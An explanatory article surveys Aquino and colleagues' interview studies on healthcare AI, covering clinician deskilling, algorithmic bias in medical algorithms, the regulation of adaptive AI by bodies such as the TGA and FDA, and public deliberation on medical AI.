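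He also co-leads the association's empirical bioethics stream and belongs to Wiser Healthcare, a research collaboration that aims to reduce overdiagnosis and overtreatment. Carter was already part of Wiser Healthcare when the AI project began. Aquino remains connected to Macquarie University, which lists him as an outside member of what appears to be an advisory board. Justin Oakley, who examined Aquino's master's thesis, chairs the board.

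## What has his research on healthcare AI found?

Aquino's interviews showed that people who build, use and regulate healthcare AI disagree about whether it will cause doctors to lose skills, whether it treats some patients unfairly, and how governments should regulate systems that keep changing. He and his co-authors describe these disagreements in three papers and also take positions of their own, most firmly on bias, where they say that some participants are wrong.

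### Which tasks should AI take over?

In *Utopia versus dystopia*, Aquino and colleagues examine deskilling. Participants' level of worry about it depended partly on how much of medicine they wanted to automate.

A few wanted no automation at all. They saw medicine as a set of human skills, and expected that automating even simple tasks would lead to automating whole jobs. One consumer representative said doctors had already lost many of their hands-on skills and just looked for whatever was in bold on the test results.

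A few others wanted to automate everything possible, though some added that patients must end up better off. One regulatory expert thought that any task software was taking over was not worth a physician's time. A developer hoped that cheap automated reading of mammograms could give poorer countries the kind of care rich ones have.

Most participants wanted to automate some tasks but not others. They thought AI suited simple, repetitive and tedious work, and that people should keep work that is complex, varied or requires seeing the patient's situation as a whole. They also tended to assign low-prestige tasks to machines and prestigious, fulfilling ones to doctors. Unlike a task's complexity, its prestige reflects only how doctors feel about it, not whether a machine can do it well.

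Some participants who wanted partial automation would let software read a scan, but wanted a person to provide care, such as explaining the result to a frightened patient. Participants who favoured full automation also talked about care, but they meant access to a health service, whoever or whatever provides it. Aquino and colleagues worry that automation could reduce our idea of care to access alone.

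These positions are better read as lines of argument than as separate groups of participants, because the paper quotes the same participant, number 29, in support of both full and partial automation. Views also did not divide neatly by profession. Aquino and colleagues give no exact counts, only "a small number" and "the majority".

Their main point is that whether a task *can* be automated is a separate question from whether it *should* be, and that earlier classifications had concentrated on the first. For example, a doctor taking a patient's medical history uses clinical reasoning to decide what to ask next, so a developer who treats the task as form-filling may automate more than they realise.

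### How doctors gain and lose skills

Participants who feared deskilling thought doctors become experts by starting with simple tasks, making mistakes, learning from senior colleagues' corrections and slowly moving on to harder cases. They worried that if AI did the simple tasks, trainees might never become good at the hard ones.

One clinician who had researched mammogram reading said that readers improve by seeing many cases, and that years of experience don't make up for seeing few. Software that removes most of the normal scans would therefore give radiologists less practice as well as less work. A screening manager called routine cases the "rats and mice" of the job, but said they may be how people learn the complex work.

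Participants also worried about automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when it is wrong. A developer asked what would happen in the 1% of cases that a 99% accurate model gets wrong. A doctor who has stopped reading scans carefully is unlikely to notice those errors.

The more hopeful participants expected AI to make doctors better. Software could detect that a radiologist tends to miss cancers in the upper left lung and tailor training to that weakness. It could alert a tired doctor who is about to mark an abnormal heart scan as normal. It could also do the dull work, leaving doctors more time for patients.

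Some even welcomed deskilling as part of progress. Doctors used to test urine by dipping a paper strip in it and comparing the colour with a chart, which laboratories now do automatically. This example only justifies losing skills that doctors no longer need. A doctor can interpret a sugar level without ever having matched colours, but may need to have read thousands of normal mammograms to recognise an abnormal one.

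Aquino and colleagues don't predict which side will turn out to be right. They think patients can reasonably expect both humane and effective care, and they make five recommendations:

- Automate only the healthcare tasks best suited to it.
- Develop AI training systems, tailored to the clinician, that improve human skills.
- Work out which tasks clinicians need to keep doing to stay skilled, even if the tasks are mundane. The answer may vary between specialties.
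- Consider automation where it would let clinicians concentrate on more satisfying work.
- Require AI systems to show better outcomes for patients and a negligible effect on the human side of care.

Taken literally, the last recommendation would rule out a system that found many more cancers but left patients with noticeably less time to talk to a doctor, a trade some patients would probably accept. The first refers back to the participants' list of suitable tasks, which included prestige. Aquino and colleagues say that the recommendations reflect participants' concerns, and that more research is needed to find out whether they are justified and workable.

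### What has happened to doctors' skills since?

Budzyń and colleagues (2025) looked for direct evidence of whether doctors lose skills, which interviews about the future can't provide, in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. They compared colonoscopies done *without* AI in the three months before and after four Polish centres introduced AI to help doctors spot growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of patients before the introduction and 22.4% afterwards.

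The pessimists in Aquino's study would have expected this fall, but patients weren't randomly assigned to the two periods, so a different mix of patients or a heavier workload could explain some of it. The doctors were also experienced, so the results bear on whether experts lose skills, but not on the fear that trainees will never acquire them.

There is also little evidence about what would help. The NSW Agency for Clinical Innovation's *AI system implementation issues and risk mitigation*, a regularly updated evidence summary from the state where Aquino works, warns that many proposed solutions to problems with healthcare AI are theoretical or come from experts and policymakers, and that health systems have not tested them.

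The deskilling paper is also partly out of date, because most participants had narrow systems in mind, such as software for reading scans. One clinician said that no computer would be able to do abstract reasoning. General-purpose models now can, which weakens any case for reserving a task for humans because AI can't reason about it. The argument about care holds up better, since a patient may want to hear bad news from a person however capable the software is.

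### Is healthcare AI biased?

In the second paper, on algorithmic bias, Aquino and colleagues give the example of an American system for diagnosing skin cancer, which developers had trained mainly on images of light skin. It was about half as accurate on African-American patients.

Most participants thought bias was a problem in healthcare AI, a position the paper calls "bias-critical". These participants, mainly clinicians and regulators, worried about patients' safety and about worsening inequalities, and some criticised the belief that computers are objective.

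A small group accepted that AI was biased but thought its benefits mattered more. Aquino and colleagues call this the "bias-apologist" view. An entrepreneur said that patients were already used to harm from biased doctors. A screening manager added that an algorithm's biases can at least be measured. This is a fair point, but it only helps patients if someone measures the biases and acts on the results.

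Another small group denied there was a problem. Some thought bias happened in other industries, or in the United States but not in Australia. Others thought bias could not affect medical images. A clinician argued that a rib fracture is a rib fracture whatever the patient's race.

Aquino and colleagues reply that the deniers are factually wrong. They cite evidence that patients from minority groups in the United States disproportionately attend hospitals with poorer imaging technology and fewer specialist readers, and that Australia and Britain have similar disparities. Developers then train AI on the resulting images and diagnoses.

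That counters the claim that the data are neutral. Aquino cites better evidence against the claim that bodies look alike on a scan in *Making decisions* (2023), his sole-authored article in the *Australian Journal of General Practice*. Larrazabal and colleagues had trained a system to diagnose chest diseases from X-rays. It performed consistently worse on women when trained on men's X-rays, and consistently worse on men when trained on women's. So it matters whose images developers use, even when the X-rays show the same part of the body.

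### Who has to do something about it?

Participants who wanted action disagreed about who should take it. Some, mainly developers and data scientists, said the solution lay outside science and technology. One developer said the technical answer was to have enough data from every group, but getting those data was not a technical problem. Others, from a range of professions, thought everyone involved shared the responsibility.

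The solutions people proposed tended to follow their training. Clinicians, developers and researchers suggested better data management, validation tests and artificial datasets. Regulatory and legal experts added patient involvement, representation of marginalised groups and legal action. One clinician wanted researchers to be more honest about their results, for example by saying so if a system reads chest X-rays well only in white men over 70.

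Aquino and colleagues side with those who thought everyone was responsible, using the philosopher Miranda Fricker's argument about implicit prejudice, which people absorb from their society without noticing. Fricker argues that we can be responsible for a prejudice even if we are not to blame for having it, because we are responsible for some things we should have known and some we ought to be able to control. A person in that position may have to make amends, or help change an institution's procedures to prevent the harm from recurring.

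Aquino and colleagues apply this to both groups of doubters. Those who deny bias should have known about it, since they work in the field and the evidence is available. Those who say they only use the data they can get may not have caused the problem, but they should be able to control parts of their own work. So developers can't escape responsibility by saying that society created the bias.

The argument works best for modest duties. A start-up can't change how a country spends its health budget, but it can choose what its system predicts, test the system on different groups and publish the results. Fricker's principle leaves open how much more a developer "ought to be able to control", which is much of what the participants disagreed about.

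Aquino and colleagues also say that the deniers had unknowingly absorbed society's prejudices, but the interviews don't establish this. The clinician who talked about rib fractures, for example, may have had a mistaken theory about X-rays. The team also had no data on participants' race or gender, so they couldn't check whether people from groups that bias tends to harm were less likely to deny it. The conclusion doesn't depend on prejudice being the explanation, because an expert should know the evidence whatever the reason for missing it.

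Some apologists in the study also wanted action on bias, although Aquino and his co-authors write in their discussion that only the bias-critical view supported action. A colleague who thinks AI is worth having despite its biases may therefore still agree to test for them, which helps anyone trying to reduce bias.

### Should developers record race and gender?

Some participants, mostly researchers and developers, wanted to leave race and other sensitive characteristics out of the data. They reasoned that a system with no information about ethnicity can't discriminate by it.

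Others wanted to include these characteristics, so that datasets would represent the population and health services could see whom they were failing to reach. Some of them worried about the consequences. A regulatory expert compared the problem to facial recognition, which is less accurate for people with darker skin. Adding more of their faces to the data would make the technology more accurate, but the police might then use it to treat them more aggressively.

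Many were unsure, pointing out that identities don't fit neatly into the categories that software needs. One regulatory expert claimed ten different backgrounds and asked which one to use.

Aquino and colleagues leave the question open, but one of their examples is a serious problem for the first group's view. Many US hospitals used a commercial algorithm to find patients likely to become sicker and offer them extra help. Its training data did not include race, but a team led by Ziad Obermeyer found that it still selected too few black patients, even when they were sicker than the white patients it selected.

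This happened because the algorithm used the cost of a patient's healthcare as a proxy for need, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the American health system spends less on black patients because of existing bias, so a black patient will tend to have cost less than an equally ill white patient. The algorithm therefore predicted a lower need for the black patient and was less likely to offer help.

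Removing race from the data could not prevent this, because the bias came in through the costs. Obermeyer's team had to compare black and white patients to find the error, which is a good reason to record race for testing. That does not mean an algorithm should use race to make its predictions. In this case the more obvious remedy was to predict illness instead of cost.

### His advice to GPs

In *Making decisions*, Aquino explains algorithmic bias to general practitioners as part of a cycle. Social prejudice affects how clinicians treat patients, and both affect the records that developers use to build AI. He cites evidence that implicit bias leads Australian practitioners to underestimate Aboriginal people's pain, which delays treatment. A system trained on those practitioners' notes could learn to do the same.

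He also points out that medical devices were biased long before AI. Pulse oximeters, which shine light through the skin to measure oxygen in the blood, are less accurate for people with darker skin, and doctors kept using them despite evidence of this.

He advises doctors to ask what data a system learned from and how well it performs, and to keep using their own judgement and empathy. He admits that this gives an individual GP little guidance. Obermeyer and colleagues had written a four-step guide to checking algorithms for bias, but they meant it for health managers, policymakers and regulators. The advice to rely on judgement also fits poorly with Aquino's other findings. Doctors have biases of their own, and if AI does erode their skills, they will become worse at catching its mistakes.

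Aquino also warns that an algorithm can be fair when a hospital introduces it and become biased later. This might happen when another hospital with different patients adopts it. The problem is even more worrying if the algorithm keeps changing.

### Why is adaptive AI hard to regulate?

An adaptive AI system keeps changing after doctors start using it. Regulators designed their rules for devices that stay the same, such as hip implants. They check the evidence, approve the device and restrict later changes. If a system for reading mammograms learns from each new scan, the version in use after a year may perform differently from the one the regulator approved.

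Aquino, Rogers and colleagues used the same interviews to examine this problem in *Defining change* (2024). Participants from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United States and the United Kingdom described AI as an unusually complex product to regulate and said there was no accepted definition of an adaptive change. They also reported different approaches to deciding when a change is significant, and uncertainty about how the rules applied.

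Aquino and colleagues concluded that device regulators could not deal with this alone. They proposed supplementing the existing safety rules with high-level coordination between regulators, professional accreditation agencies, medical organisations and health services, including new arrangements for who monitors, evaluates and oversees changes. This makes sense because a hospital may notice before the regulator that a system has started to miss cancers. But coordination will not help much until the parties agree on which changes matter.

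According to *Who moved my scan?* (2025), developers often switch off a system's ability to learn when they deploy it, so that they don't need new approval from the US Food and Drug Administration. This makes the system more predictable but also stops it from improving or adjusting to local patients.

*Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* (2026) explains that China requires an algorithm in clinical use to be locked, so that the same input always gives the same result. If a manufacturer changes the algorithm itself, the regulator normally has to review it again. If the manufacturer only retrains it on new data, a review is necessary when performance differs by a statistically significant amount. This is the kind of clear definition Aquino's participants found lacking, but a trivial difference can be statistically significant in a large enough test,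 and a small test can miss a serious one.

The United States now also lets manufacturers describe future changes in a "predetermined change control plan", and the regulator approves the plan instead of each update. *Co-Lifecycle Governance for Learning Medical AI* contrasts this with the European Union's more precautionary, rights-based approach, which includes the AI Act, and with South Korea's Digital Medical Products Act, one of the first comprehensive laws for medical AI that continues to learn.

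Australia is moving towards the American approach. Its regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), acknowledged in a 2025 review that its processes were based on the assumption that models are static, according to the law firm Mallesons' *It's alive and growing*. The TGA reported in *Clarifying and strengthening the regulation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* that 64% of those it consulted thought its basic safety principles still suited AI, but that respondents wanted more guidance on checking adaptive and generative systems. It has since drafted guidance on change control plans, which The Medical Republic's *TGA giving AI updates a longer leash* describes as a shift from approving each update to approving how a device may change.

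These plans address part of the participants' complaint, because the manufacturer and the regulator agree beforehand on what may change. They work less well for changes that nobody foresaw. A series of small updates can also change a product's purpose. The TGA has warned companies about this, as the law firm Allens explains in *Same rules, smarter tools* (2026).

### What did members of the public want?

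Aquino has also helped study public opinion on healthcare AI. For *Understanding Public Judgements on Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, Frost, Aquino and colleagues (2025) held eight discussion groups with 47 Australians. Most supported healthcare AI on certain conditions, and they felt strongly that patients' interests should guide its development and control.

In *How should artificial intelligence be used in Australian health care?* (2024), Carter, Aquino and colleagues asked a citizens' jury of 30 adults when, if ever, Australian health systems should use AI to detect or diagnose disease. The jurors read a handbook, watched talks by four experts and questioned them, so the organisers' choice of experts and reading may have influenced the result.

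Carter and colleagues report that the jurors' main recommendation was a charter and framework for healthcare AI under independent governance. The jurors also made recommendations on fairness and bias, clinician training, and the evaluation of AI systems, all of which the professionals had argued about in Aquino's interviews.
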